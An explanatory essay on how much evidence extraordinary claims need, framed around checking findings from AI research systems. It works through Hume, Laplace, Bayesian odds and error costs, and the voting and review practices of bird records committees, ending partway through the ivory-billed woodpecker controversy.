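# Standards of Evidence for Extraordinary Claims by AI Research Systems

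## What makes a claim extraordinary, and what does it take to accept one?

A standard of evidence is the amount of support a claim needs before people treat it as established. Criminal courts and drug regulators have different standards, and most sciences have several that they seldom write down. AI research systems are software, usually built on language models, that carries out several steps of research and reports a finding with little human direction. Where to set the standard for these systems has become a practical question because they can report findings faster than anyone can check them. Bird recorders have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades, because birdwatchers report more remarkable sightings than experts can confirm in person.

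On 5 September 2026, somebody in Virkie, near the southern tip of Shetland, spotted an Egyptian nightjar, a desert bird of North Africa and Asia. It was the first sighting in Scotland, according to Shetland News' *Scotland-first sighting of rare bird in Virkie* (2026). In a hypothetical second case, an AI research system searches the literature, reanalyses some patient records and writes a paper reporting that a cheap, long-used blood pressure drug slows memory loss in old age. Both reports would be remarkable if true, but both could have an ordinary explanation. The bird could be a more common species of nightjar seen in odd light, and the drug result could come from a coding error.

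In this report, a claim is a statement about the world that could turn out to be false, such as "this bird was an Egyptian nightjar". An extraordinary claim is one that was very improbable given what people knew before its evidence came in. Evidence is anything that makes a claim more or less probable, such as a photograph, a field description, or a dataset with the code that processed it. Accepting a claim means deciding to treat it as established for some purpose, such as adding the bird to a national list or prescribing a drug. A reviewer may think a claim is probably true and still decline to accept it. For birds, a records committee of experts votes on whether to accept a claim.

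### Hume, Laplace and Sagan

Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) is the classic statement of the idea that extraordinary claims need more support than ordinary ones. Hume argued that we trust witnesses because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. But experience also shows how often a given kind of event occurs. When a witness reports something rare, these two kinds of evidence conflict, and the listener should be only as confident as the difference between them warrants. A miracle violates the laws of nature, so all experience of how nature works counts against it. Hume's test was to ask which would be the greater miracle, that the event happened or that the testimony is false, and to reject the greater.

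Hume also raised the awkward case of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume said the prince "reasoned justly", even though he was wrong. In a later note, quoted at length in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Loxton, 2012), Hume explained that ice was extraordinary to someone from a warm climate but not miraculous. The prince had never seen water in a Russian winter, so the reports were unlike anything he had experienced but did not contradict his experience. Strong testimony should eventually have persuaded him.

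The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the argument in numbers early in the nineteenth century. The more extraordinary the event, he wrote, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs". Suppose an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports which color was drawn. In 10,000 such draws, the white ball would appear about 10 times, and the witness would report it correctly 9 times. A black ball would appear 9,990 times, and the witness would misreport it as white 999 times. Only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball would be true. The witness is as honest as ever, but more than 99% of these reports are wrong because the white ball is so rarely drawn.

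The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is the astronomer Carl Sagan's, and his 1979 book *Broca's Brain* made it famous. Versions of it are much older. Loxton found one in an 1824 attack on the Quakers and another in newspaper interviews with Joseph Rinn, a friend of Houdini's who exposed spirit mediums. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi also wrote "extraordinary proof" in a 1975 letter, before Sagan's book, though Loxton puts Sagan first by misdating the book to 1974. In Truzzi's illustration, a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands last Saturday needs little support, while one who reports seeing two men floating in the air needs a great deal, even though the first may be lying and the second telling the truth. The slogan is incomplete, because believers can adopt it as easily as sceptics. Nineteenth-century clergymen used the same phrase to defend their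 faith, confident that the biblical miracles met the standard.

In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, the geologist Deming (2016) argues that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" in his maxim, which let people apply the word to any idea the majority disliked. Deming's example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period. Sediments of that age contain glass and carbon spherules and are rich in iridium, yet two critics called the hypothesis extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence. Truzzi did define the word, as "unexpected", but what counts as unexpected varies from person to person.

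Deming would follow Hume and call a claim extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts it exactly. The claim that a stone hung in the air qualifies. The claim that a machine could fly never did, however many stones had fallen, because stones have no wings or engines. On this view, cold fusion does not qualify either, unless the identical apparatus has already failed many times. If even one parameter is changed, a new positive result has one observation in its favour and none against it.

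The flying machine example is fair, but the reasoning in the cold fusion example would also apply to perpetual motion machines. Their inventors nearly always change a parameter, so on Deming's count every new design would start with no evidence against it. The count leaves out how earlier claims of the same kind turned out. This is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that are true, before anyone examines the evidence for a particular one. A low base rate makes a claim extraordinary, whether or not it surprises anyone. Deming is right that novelty alone does not. If an AI research system reports the melting point of a compound that nobody has measured, the result is new, but it may well belong to a kind of claim that is usually right.

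This reply only partly answers the worry, because somebody has to choose the "kind". The Virkie nightjar belongs among all reports of birds new to Scotland, but also among reports from Shetland, where stray migrants turn up often, and the two groups may have quite different base rates. (Reports with good photographs would be a third group, but a reviewer who used it could not then count the photograph again as evidence.) So reviewers can still disagree about how extraordinary a claim is, but they would at least be disagreeing about a number that past cases can help them estimate.

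### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic behind Laplace's urn has a compact general form. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

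A claim's odds of being true are called its prior odds before the evidence is considered and its posterior odds afterwards. These odds express what Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012), a Bayesian defence of the slogan, calls epistemic probability, which is how probable a statement is given a particular body of knowledge. It can therefore differ between two people who know different things.

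Suppose that 1 in 10,000 claims of some kind is true, and that a method of checking passes every true claim and wrongly passes one false claim in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. Multiply prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 1,000 and the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 10. The claim has about a 9% chance of being true. Counting heads gives the same answer: among 10,000 claims the one true claim passes, and so do about ten false ones. People tend to find this surprising, since a method that errs once in 1,000 false cases sounds as if it should be right 99.9% of the time. It is, if half the claims that reach it are true. The same check, with the same error rate, gives very different results elsewhere:

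| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds (rounded) | Chance that a claim which passes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 111 to 1 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

A second check of the same quality would raise the last row from 9% to about 99% if its errors were independent of the first check's, which is a large assumption.

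"Extraordinary evidence" in this framework means a large likelihood ratio, and such evidence can look ordinary. In another of Laplace's examples, the thousand balls in the urn are numbered, and the same witness, truthful nine times in ten, announces that number 79 was drawn. The prior odds are 1 to 999, as they were for the white ball, but the announcement is now 90% likely to be true. A witness who misreports a numbered draw has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, so the likelihood ratio is almost 9,000. With the white ball, a witness who misreports a black draw can only say "white", so the ratio is 9. People who object to the slogan sometimes point out that everyone believes a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers, improbable as those numbers were, and the numbered balls explain why that belief is justified.

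Ratios of this size are common. The essay *strong evidence is common* gives the example of a person who tells you "I can juggle", which is very strong evidence that they can, because few people who can't juggle would say so. One observation can outweigh a million on the other side if hardly anything else could have produced it, contrary to the idea, which Deming takes from Hume, that it would take a million and one. For example, a single nightjar caught in Scotland outweighs all the days when birdwatchers there saw none.

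The hard part is working out what else could have produced the evidence. Suppose the statistics on the blood pressure drug would arise by chance once in a million times if the drug did nothing. If chance were the only other explanation, the likelihood ratio would be about a million. But if one in 200 analyses like this one also contains a coding error that would produce the same result, the ratio can't be much more than 200, however strong the statistics are. The limit depends on the most common way of being wrong, which for a bird sighting may be mistaking a similar species for the one reported. An AI research system may most often go wrong by doing something no human analyst would do, which makes the limit harder to estimate.

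### Two kinds of error, and what they cost

A reviewer can make a false positive, which is accepting a false claim, or a false negative, which is failing to accept a true one. A verdict of "not proven" on a true claim is a false negative, just as a verdict of "false" is. The prince who would not believe in ice reasoned soundly and still made a false negative, and any standard strict enough to keep out false claims will also keep out some true ones. If the evidence stays the same, changing the standard reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

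The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Accepting that the drug is safe requires more confidence than accepting that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

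Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept any claim. They could report its probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and argued that announcing a probability is itself a decision that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Heather Douglas took the argument further in 2000, using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver before anyone could compute a probability, and leaning either way in those classifications shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives in the result. Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive where it is possible, but the people who keep a national bird list must either include a species or leave it out, and a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a drug.

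The rule that follows takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given all the evidence. Accepting it does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Declining does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost of declining is p times the cost of a false negative. Accepting is the better choice when the first product is smaller than the second. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a false negative leaves p/(1 − p), the posterior odds, on one side:

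accept when posterior odds > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative

Suppose the drug discussed earlier passed the check in the worked example, so the odds that it works are 1 to 10. If prescribing a useless drug to millions of people would be 20 times as bad as missing a useful one, the odds need to exceed 20 to 1, and the claim falls short by a factor of 200. The same evidence could still justify paying for a proper trial. A wasted trial might be only a fiftieth as bad as a missed treatment, in which case odds of 1 to 50 are enough, and the claim easily exceeds them. On a natural reading, Hume's test is the special case in which the two errors are equally bad, so any odds better than even are enough.

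The harm from a wrong verdict also depends on how easily the verdict can be reversed. If reviewers can reopen a case when new evidence arrives, rejecting a true claim only delays its acceptance, so a stricter threshold makes sense. A stricter threshold also makes sense when a false claim would be hard to withdraw because others had already built on it. The rule optimistically assumes that someone can quantify these harms, but rough estimates are often enough to distinguish a threshold of 2 to 1 from one of 200 to 1.

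It also gives some content to the phrase "burden of proof". Pigliucci and Boudry complain that in disputes over alleged pseudoscience each side tends to shift the burden to the other as a rhetorical move, and they think Bayesian decision theory can make the concept rigorous. In the terms used here, the burden on a claim is the likelihood ratio it still needs, which is the prior odds against it multiplied by the cost ratio. For the drug as a prescription, that is 9,999 × 20, or about 200,000. For an everyday claim it may be less than 1, in which case the claim can be accepted without further evidence. So8res (2016), in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, warns that people tempted to reject an ordinary claim often demand extraordinary evidence for it, a habit known as motivated skepticism. A reviewer who dislikes AI research systems could do this to every result they produce, including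 routine ones, while believing that this was rigorous.

### True, new, important

The discussion so far has covered only whether a claim is true. When people call something a discovery, they usually mean that it is also new and important, and a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" may not show which of the three was in doubt.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A good photograph could help identify the Virkie bird as an Egyptian nightjar, but showing that it was Scotland's first requires checking old notebooks and museum collections. Whether the sighting matters depends on what follows from it. Ornithologists learn little from one lost migrant, but a series of them might point to a change in the species' range. Similarly, the drug's effect could be real but already published in a journal that the system never searched, or real and unreported but too small for any patient to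 notice.

Importance is also a poor guide to what counts as a discovery. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman compare the Chinese farmers who found the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 with Jocelyn Bell Burnell, the doctoral student who noticed the first pulsar as a bit of "scruff" on a chart recorder in 1967. Both finds transformed a discipline, but most people would credit only Bell Burnell with a scientific discovery. The usual explanation is that discoverers need expertise, which would rule out AI systems. Duede and Friedman reject this explanation because Bell Burnell could not at first explain what she had seen. They credit a discovery to whoever, or whatever, reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. A reviewer can judge whether a finding is real without settling who or what should get credit for it.

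In the acceptance rule, the odds concern only whether a claim is true. Its importance affects how much harm a mistake would do. An important claim does more harm if it is wrongly accepted, but also if it is wrongly rejected, so importance alone is no reason for a stricter or looser bar. Novelty can affect the odds, but only indirectly. An effect's absence from the literature counts against it if many capable people have looked for it, but means very little if nobody has looked, and AI research systems can look in a great many places where nobody has.

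## How does a bird records committee reach a verdict?

On 15 January 2014, John Garrett photographed a dark sea duck on Monterey Bay, California. It looked like a Stejneger's Scoter, which breeds in northern Asia and winters along the Asian coast. California had no accepted record of the species, and the state's records committee rejected the claim. The committee later reopened the case and accepted the record. Benson, Birch and Brady (2026) announced the duck as the state's first in *The 50th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee*.

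The California Bird Records Committee has been voting on rare birds since 1970. Its *Bylaws*, last revised in January 2026, define a record as the documentation submitted as proof of a bird's identity and presence. Members therefore vote on the documentation, and they can reject a genuine sighting if it is poorly documented.

California's bird records committee reviews only some sightings. It generally reviews species that have occurred in the state 50 times or fewer, or no more than twice a year on average over the past decade. It also reviews any species new to the state and some that are hard to identify. This is a crude but workable way to decide which claims are extraordinary. It uses the bird's rarity as a proxy for the base rate of true reports, which nobody knows in advance.

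### Nine votes and up to four rounds

A new record goes first to the secretary, who numbers it (the scoter was 2014-187), looks for gaps and may ask the observer for more detail. Nine voting members then judge it separately, and none may abstain. Sitting members elect new ones for their skill at identifying birds, and each member must step down for a time after three years. In the first round, members should not lobby one another before voting, though they may consult anyone outside the committee. A member who votes "not accept" in that round should give written reasons, and in later rounds every member should.

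The bylaws set no standard of proof. Each member's criteria are "an individual matter", so one may require near certainty while another accepts a strong likelihood. The standard comes from the number of members who have to agree. The committee accepts a record if at most one member votes "not accept" on identification, and rejects it if five or more do. If two to four do, members vote again after seeing all the earlier votes and comments. If three rounds produce no decision, they discuss the record at a meeting and vote a fourth and last time, when two votes against the identification defeat it even if the other seven members accept it.

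The California Bird Records Committee's *Annual Meeting Minutes* (2025) include several tallies. A claimed Willow Warbler had failed 1–8 in its first round. An Oriental Greenfinch had passed 8–1 in its second, and a member who wanted a third round could not find a seconder. A Slaty-backed Gull from 2012 had failed 4–5, and a member seconded the motion for another round. Members also discussed a silent flycatcher from San Diego that was either an Alder or a Willow Flycatcher, two species that look very similar. Peter Pyle showed the others how to separate them by the spacing of the wing feathers, and the record went to a second round. Benson and colleagues report that the committee accepted it unanimously as an Alder. Later rounds can spread knowledge that only one or two members had at the start.

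The committee has a faster process for easier records. It keeps a list of species that have at least 20 accepted records and are fairly easy to identify from a good photograph, video or sound recording. The secretary sends well-documented records of these species to all members in a batch. Any member who objects within two weeks can send a record to a full second round, and silence counts as a vote to accept.

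A bird must be correctly identified and must also have arrived naturally. Members vote on the two questions separately, and the committee can accept a record despite two "not accept" votes on natural arrival, but only one on identification. In November 2024, somebody found a Red-tailed Tropicbird on a container ship in the port of Los Angeles. The committee agreed on the species, but five members voted against the record because they could not tell when or where the bird had boarded on the voyage from China. That year the committee also turned down a Yellow-headed Caracara, a mainly South American bird of prey that had been scavenging at a butcher's shop. Dissenting members thought it might have come by ship, and they knew of no records from northern Mexico or the south-western United States. If such records start to appear, the committee may reconsider this bird, because they would raise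 the prior odds that it came by itself, even if its file stayed the same.

Anyone may ask to see a file, including the members' comments, whether or not the record was accepted. The annual report also explains why records failed, but does not name the observer when the problem was identification. An Upland Sandpiper record, for example, failed because its brief description did not rule out other shorebirds.

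The rules for reopening a case depend on the first verdict. A member who doubts an accepted record can ask in writing for a new review, and a simple majority of the members can grant it. For a rejected record, a majority must first agree that there is new and substantial evidence. In the second vote, five of nine members can remove an accepted record, but at least eight must vote to accept one that was rejected on identification. An accepted record therefore stays on the list even if four members doubt it, though the same four doubts would keep a new record off. This avoids constant revision of the list but also makes old mistakes harder to correct.

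The scoter met the higher standard, although the evidence for it had earlier seemed too weak. Benson and colleagues credit advice from European experts and a better understanding of how to identify the species. The photographs were soft, but members agreed that they showed a yellow stripe on the side of the bill, a knob of the right shape and black flanks.

### What the voting rule does

Suppose a record is wrong but plausible enough that each of the nine members independently has a 50% chance of accepting it. The members can vote in 512 equally likely ways. One of these has no "not accept" votes and nine have exactly one, so the record passes the first round 10 times in 512, or about 2%. It fails outright 50% of the time and goes to another round 48% of the time.

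If each of the nine members accepts a sound record with 95% probability, all nine accept it 63% of the time (0.95⁹) and exactly one objects another 30% of the time (9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸), so it passes the first round 93% of the time. Nearly all the rest go to a second round, and only about one sound record in 30,000 fails in the first.

The committee required unanimity when it began, according to *The Functioning of the Rare Bird Committee*, an article from that time. In January 2025, members discussed expanding the committee to 12 members, and most wanted to keep the limit of one dissenting vote on identification.

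| Rule for passing the first round | Wrong record passes (each member 50% likely to accept) | Sound record passes (each member 95% likely to accept) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of nine | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Nine members, at most one against | 2.0% | 93% |
| Nine members, unanimous | 0.2% | 63% |
| Twelve members, at most one against | 0.3% | 88% |

A committee can use a strict threshold because a sound record that misses it usually gets another round of voting. If members voted afresh and independently in all four rounds, more than 99.9% of sound records would eventually pass, and the share of wrong records accepted would rise only from 2% to 3.6%. But members have read one another's comments by the second round, which can correct mistakes or spread them.

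By Bayes' rule, passing the first round multiplies the odds that a record is sound by about 48 (93% divided by 2%, before rounding). That figure depends heavily on how convincing the wrong records are, so the same nine people using the same rule can provide strong evidence about one species and very little about another. If a misidentified bird resembles the rarity so closely that each member has an 80% chance of accepting it, it passes 44% of the time, and a pass only doubles the odds.

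The calculation also assumes that members err independently. If they always erred together, nine votes would be no more reliable than one, and the plausible wrong record would pass half the time. Suppose instead that in only one wrong case out of ten, all nine members rely on the same faulty identification guide and vote to accept, while they vote independently on the rest. The wrong record would then pass about 12% of the time instead of 2%, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 48 to 8.

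A ban on lobbying keeps members from misleading one another, but it doesn't correct errors or gaps in the published knowledge they all use. In January 2025, the California Bird Records Committee withdrew three Winter Wren records from a forthcoming report because members felt they had misjudged them. At the time, two researchers, Ethan Monk and Marty Freeland, were working out how to identify the species in California by sight and sound. Under the committee's rules, one mistaken member cannot settle a record, so if those verdicts were wrong, more than one member must have misjudged each record. A panel of AI reviewers that all ran on the same language model would also be vulnerable to shared errors, probably more so.

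### Britain's second committee

Britain divides the work between two bodies. The British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC), formed in 1959, has ten voting members. County recorders and bird observatories elect them, whereas the California committee chooses its own new members. The BBRC judges records of rare birds throughout Britain, and for species already on the national list it also considers whether the bird was wild. It is more lenient about origin than the California committee, since a majority of its voters must doubt that a bird was wild before the record moves to an appendix, while three doubters out of nine can stop a record in California.

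Two committees must accept a first record for Britain. The British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC) has special criteria for these claims, set out in an appendix to its constitution, which it describes as a way to make sure that a claim is "totally robust" before it goes any further. If the BBRC accepts the identification, the file goes to the British Ornithologists' Union Records Committee (BOURC), which keeps the official British List. The BOURC checks the identification again and very rarely disagrees, but sends the file back if it does. If it agrees, it investigates whether the bird was wild, and the file circulates until it has at least seven votes.

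That investigation can go well beyond the bird itself. The British Ornithologists' Union's *What is the BOURC and what does it do?* describes the case of a Paddyfield Pipit. Some old accounts called the species migratory, but the committee reviewed museum specimens and the literature and found no evidence that it travels long distances. This helped to keep it off the List. Different sets of members have also rejected a Mugimaki Flycatcher several times. Ornithologists expect the species to reach Britain naturally one day, but each time members thought this particular bird was too likely to have escaped from captivity.

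In the simple model above, a wrong record that had to pass two independent committees would get through about once in 2,600 attempts. The British committees are less independent than that. The BBRC's chair sits on the BOURC, though the chair does not normally vote on records at the BBRC. Some other people serve on both committees, and the second committee knows that the first has accepted the record. The second review probably helps mainly because the BOURC asks about the bird's origin, which requires different expertise.

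Two-stage review can also be slow. Britain's first Northern Harrier was seen in 1982 but not accepted until 2007. California has only one stage, but Pyle complained at the 2025 meeting that its decisions on new species were out of step with eBird, the online sightings database, and with younger birders. The committee agreed to try to decide significant records faster when the evidence was already sufficient.

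The BOURC reopens a file only if new evidence appears or if the species is in Category D, which holds birds of doubtful origin and comes up for review every five years. Ross's Goose and Falcated Duck joined the List after such reviews. The goose was seen in 1970, and the committee could confirm its identity half a century later because somebody had found the original field notes.

### What "not proven" means

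When a committee does not accept a record, people often assume it thinks the observer was wrong. The BBRC complained in *Records not accepted*, an article in the journal *British Birds*, that the term was "widely misconstrued". The NIRBC, which judges records in Northern Ireland, uses the more explicit term "not proven", and two such votes from its members block a record. The term usually means that the evidence does not establish the identification beyond reasonable doubt, not that the committee thinks the observer made a mistake. The BOURC also used "not proven" in 2024 for a record of a Trindade Petrel, listed among the British Ornithologists' Union's *Recent announcements*.

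A Snowy Owl in California shows why a committee needs such a verdict. In January 2024, an experienced observer briefly saw one from a plane taxiing at Oakland airport. The species is hard to mistake for anything else. But nobody could find the bird again, there had been no influx that winter, and the nearest known Snowy Owl was in Washington state. California had accepted only four in 25 years. Most members were uncomfortable accepting the record on such a short view, though they may well have thought the observer was right.

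Committees can sometimes accept a weaker claim instead. A goose at Arcata in northern California had several features of a Taiga Bean-Goose, but others that better fitted the similar Tundra Bean-Goose. A strong majority would not endorse it as a Taiga, so the committee reviewed it again as "Taiga/Tundra Bean-Goose" and accepted that, which kept the part of the claim that the evidence supported. Reviewers of an AI research system could likewise accept only the correlation when a paper shows a correlation but claims a cause.

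A bare "not proven" does little to help the person who submitted the record. Alan Vittery and Sara McMahon argued in *Birdwatch* magazine in 1996 that the BBRC should tell observers why it had rejected their records, and the magazine's editor has repeatedly agreed with them. The BBRC has published only selected case histories from its files to show how it works. In Northern Ireland the votes are confidential. California's open files seem clearly better to me in one respect, because an outsider can check whether a rejected record lacked detail or showed the wrong species, and so learn what evidence might change the verdict.

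### How often committees get it wrong

Committees accept most records. California accepted 178 of 208 (86%) in its 50th report, and 27 of the 30 it turned down were rejected because of doubts about the identification. Carpenter and Leopold, in *Texas Bird Records Committee Report for 2024*, report that 159 of 171 were accepted (93%). In *WBRC Spring 2026 Meeting Results* (2026), the Washington Bird Records Committee accepted 34 of 46 new records (74%). The BBRC's rate has long been around 80% to 85%. These rates don't measure accuracy, since a committee that accepted everything would score 100%. They also depend on which birds people submit.

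Error rates are much harder to find, because nobody can re-examine the bird. The best-known estimate comes from Peter Grant, who chaired the BBRC from 1976 to 1986. Grant thought about 2% of accepted records were wrong and that the committee wrongly rejected about 5%. The second figure, as usually quoted, is ambiguous. Suppose the committee receives 1,000 records and accepts 850, of which 17 are wrong. If the 5% refers to all records, the committee wrongly rejects 50, a third of its 150 rejections. If it refers only to rejections, the committee wrongly rejects seven or eight.

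The larger number seems more plausible. Baxter (2014) writes in *Rare Birds in North-East Scotland* that the great majority of BBRC rejections are for lack of detail, not misidentification. Many of those birds could have been what the observer reported.

Grant's 2% is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it is roughly what a small amount of shared error would produce. Suppose 85% of submitted records are sound and a committee uses California's first-round rule. About 0.4% of the records it accepts would be wrong if members voted independently, compared with about 2.2% with the faulty guide from the earlier example. I chose the numbers in that example, so the match doesn't test the model.

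Re-reviews provide harder evidence, and the results look much worse than 2%. The BBRC has gone back over several groups of British records that had already gained acceptance:

| Records re-examined | Number | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Greenish warbler, 1958–70 | 48 | 20 (42%) |
| Semipalmated sandpiper | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Rufous turtle dove | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| Siberian stonechat, spring records | 24 | 5 (21%) |
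| Rarest species, 1950–57 | 126 | 37 (29%) |

The last row is weak evidence about the BBRC's own accuracy, because those records predate the committee. The reviewers wanted to scrutinise every record since 1950 to a similar standard. The greenish warbler records are more awkward for the committee because they date from after it was formed. The reviewers were checking whether some of these birds, particularly the drab grey ones seen in late autumn and winter, had really been Siberian chiffchaffs, which look similar.

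These figures are compatible with Grant's. Suppose 48 of 1,000 accepted records are greenish warblers. If 20 of those 48 are wrong and all the other records are correct, the overall error rate is 2%, but the rate for greenish warblers is 42%. A low average can come from a large number of easy cases, so someone studying the hard ones cannot rely on it. Acceptance rates also vary between species. The California Bird Records Committee (2024) listed rates of 82% for Garganey, a small duck, and 56% for Crested Caracara when it discussed candidates for expedited review.

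Committees tend to re-examine groups in which they already suspect a problem, so the groups in the table are probably among the worst, and 42% is probably not typical either.

A committee may drop an accepted record because the bird was misidentified, because the standard of evidence has risen, or because somebody lost the notes, and the count of dropped records combines all three. The BBRC re-examined Britain's three accepted spectacled warblers and removed them all. It re-identified one, from 1968, as a subalpine warbler, so that acceptance had been a false positive. It decided only that the descriptions of the other two were no longer good enough, and those birds may have been spectacled warblers. An observer in 1969 had no reason to note a feature whose importance nobody had yet recognised. Much of the original documentation for 1950–57 had disappeared by the time of the review, so for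 many records the reviewers had only published accounts.

Wrongly rejected records are even harder to count. California's committee reconsiders a rejected record only if somebody produces new evidence, which few observers are likely to have years later. The scoter record is one that it did reconsider.

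## How much does a photograph or a specimen prove?

The California committee rejected the record of the Monterey scoter, then accepted it on the same photographs after people had become better at identifying the bird in them. The doubt was about identity, meaning which species the pictures showed. A sharp picture may still have been taken somewhere other than claimed, so its provenance also matters, including where and when somebody took it and what has happened to it since. Bird specimens raise both questions too. A museum skin may certainly be a snow finch but be falsely labelled as having died in Sussex.

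A claim that a species was in a certain place on a certain date is true only if both parts are true, so the part with weaker evidence limits how much can be proved.

### Why rarer species need better evidence

McKelvey, Aubry and Schwartz argued in *Using anecdotal occurrence data for rare or elusive species* (2008) that wildlife managers had made serious mistakes by treating unverifiable sightings as data. Such sightings leave nothing for anyone else to examine. They wanted the standard of evidence to rise with the rarity of the animal. The US Forest Service's *Reliance on unverifiable observations hinders successful conservation of rare, elusive wildlife species* (2008) describes their sliding scale, under which a sighting might be enough for a common species, but a species thought to be extinct would need indisputable physical evidence.

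The reasoning behind Laplace's white ball also applies to wildlife sightings. The fisher is a forest predator in the weasel family, and even experienced biologists can confuse it with the more common Pacific marten. Suppose people in some region see martens 10,000 times and mistake one in every hundred for a fisher. They will report 100 false fishers, however many real ones live there. If there are also 900 true reports, a tenth of all the reports are wrong. If there are 10 true reports, 91% are wrong, and if the fishers have died out, all the reports are wrong.

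*Use of Anecdotal Occurrence Data in Species Distribution Models* (Frey, Lewis and colleagues, 2013) summarises three cases from McKelvey and colleagues. In the Pacific states, mistaken fisher records made the animal's range look larger than it was, which delayed its conservation. In California, people failed to recognise that the state's wolverines had been an isolated population and had died out. In the south-eastern United States, reports of the ivory-billed woodpecker led agencies to spend money on a bird that was probably extinct rather than on species known to survive.

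Two of the same biologists later tested the fisher case. In *The importance of data quality for generating reliable distribution models*, Aubry, Raley and McKelvey (2017) compared 125 records backed by physical evidence, such as photographs and road-kills, with 389 unscreened ones, mostly sightings. They set aside 25 of the verified records as a test, then trained one model on the remaining verified records and another on the unscreened ones to predict where fishers live. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a place with a fisher above a randomly chosen place, so guessing would score 0.5. The model trained on verified records scored 0.78, and the other scored 0.62 despite having nearly four times as many records. The test somewhat favours the verified set, because the test records came from it. But the unscreened model also predicted good fisher habitat high in the mountains,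 where martens live but fishers don't.

The unscreened set has 94 records of fishers in western Washington between 1955 and 1992. From 1990 to 1997, researchers ran remote cameras in the region for more than 17,000 nights and did not photograph a single fisher. Some of the older reports may have been right, since the last fishers could have died in between, but a map based on those 94 records would have shown a population that the camera surveys did not detect.

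A large set of sightings can also look convincing because many observers made the same mistake. Aubry and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Lozier and others trained the same kind of model on reported sightings of Sasquatch, the legendary ape of North American forests. The model scored above 0.98, but the range it predicted closely matched that of the black bear, presumably because people had been seeing bears.

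A sliding scale should depend on how easily something more common could produce the same report, as well as on rarity. Frey and colleagues studied the white-nosed coati, a relative of the raccoon that is rare in the American Southwest but hard to mistake for anything else. It is active by day and travels in noisy groups. Only 55 of their 317 records had physical evidence, yet models that included the sightings predicted much the same range as models that left them out. The researchers concluded that sightings are usable if the species is easy to identify and somebody grades each report for reliability. This seems right to me, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which the number of false reports is the number of lookalikes multiplied by the rate of confusion.

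The stricter standard can be met. In February 2008 a remote camera photographed a wolverine in California's Sierra Nevada, where biologists believed the species had been extinct since 1922. The photographs settled the identification but not where the animal had come from. According to the Ecology Center's *Lonesome Stranger*, the nearest known population was about 600 miles away, and people immediately asked whether someone had released a captive. Moriarty, Zielinski and colleagues (2009), in *Wolverine Confirmation in California after Nearly a Century*, extracted DNA from droppings and hair. The animal was a male, most closely related to wolverines from the western edge of the Rocky Mountains, so it was not a survivor of the old Californian population. (Ancestry alone can't show whether it walked to California or travelled in a crate.)

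### The Arkansas woodpecker

The ivory-billed woodpecker was the largest woodpecker in the United States. The last U.S. sighting that most experts accept was in a Louisiana forest in April 1944, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes Delisting 23 Species*. In early 2004 a kayaker reported one in the swamps of eastern Arkansas, and searchers went to look for it. On 25 April a video camera running in David Luneau's canoe recorded a large black-and-white bird flying away from a tree trunk. The bird is in view for about four seconds and is badly blurred.

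In June 2005 *Science* published a paper by John Fitzpatrick and colleagues, many of them from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which led the search and had a stake in its result. They concluded that the video and several sightings confirmed the existence of at least one male ivory-billed woodpecker. Their case rested on the bird's size and, above all, the white in its plumage. An ivory-bill has a broad white band along the rear edge of the wing, above and below. The common pileated woodpecker, which is nearly as large, normally has a dark rear edge, with white on the front part of the underwing.

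David Sibley, who wrote and illustrated a leading American field guide, and three colleagues argued in *Science* in March 2006 that no feature in the video ruled out a normal pileated woodpecker. They thought the white that Fitzpatrick's group saw on the upper side of the wing was the underside, which showed as the bird twisted its wings in flight. Fitzpatrick's group disagreed in the same issue.

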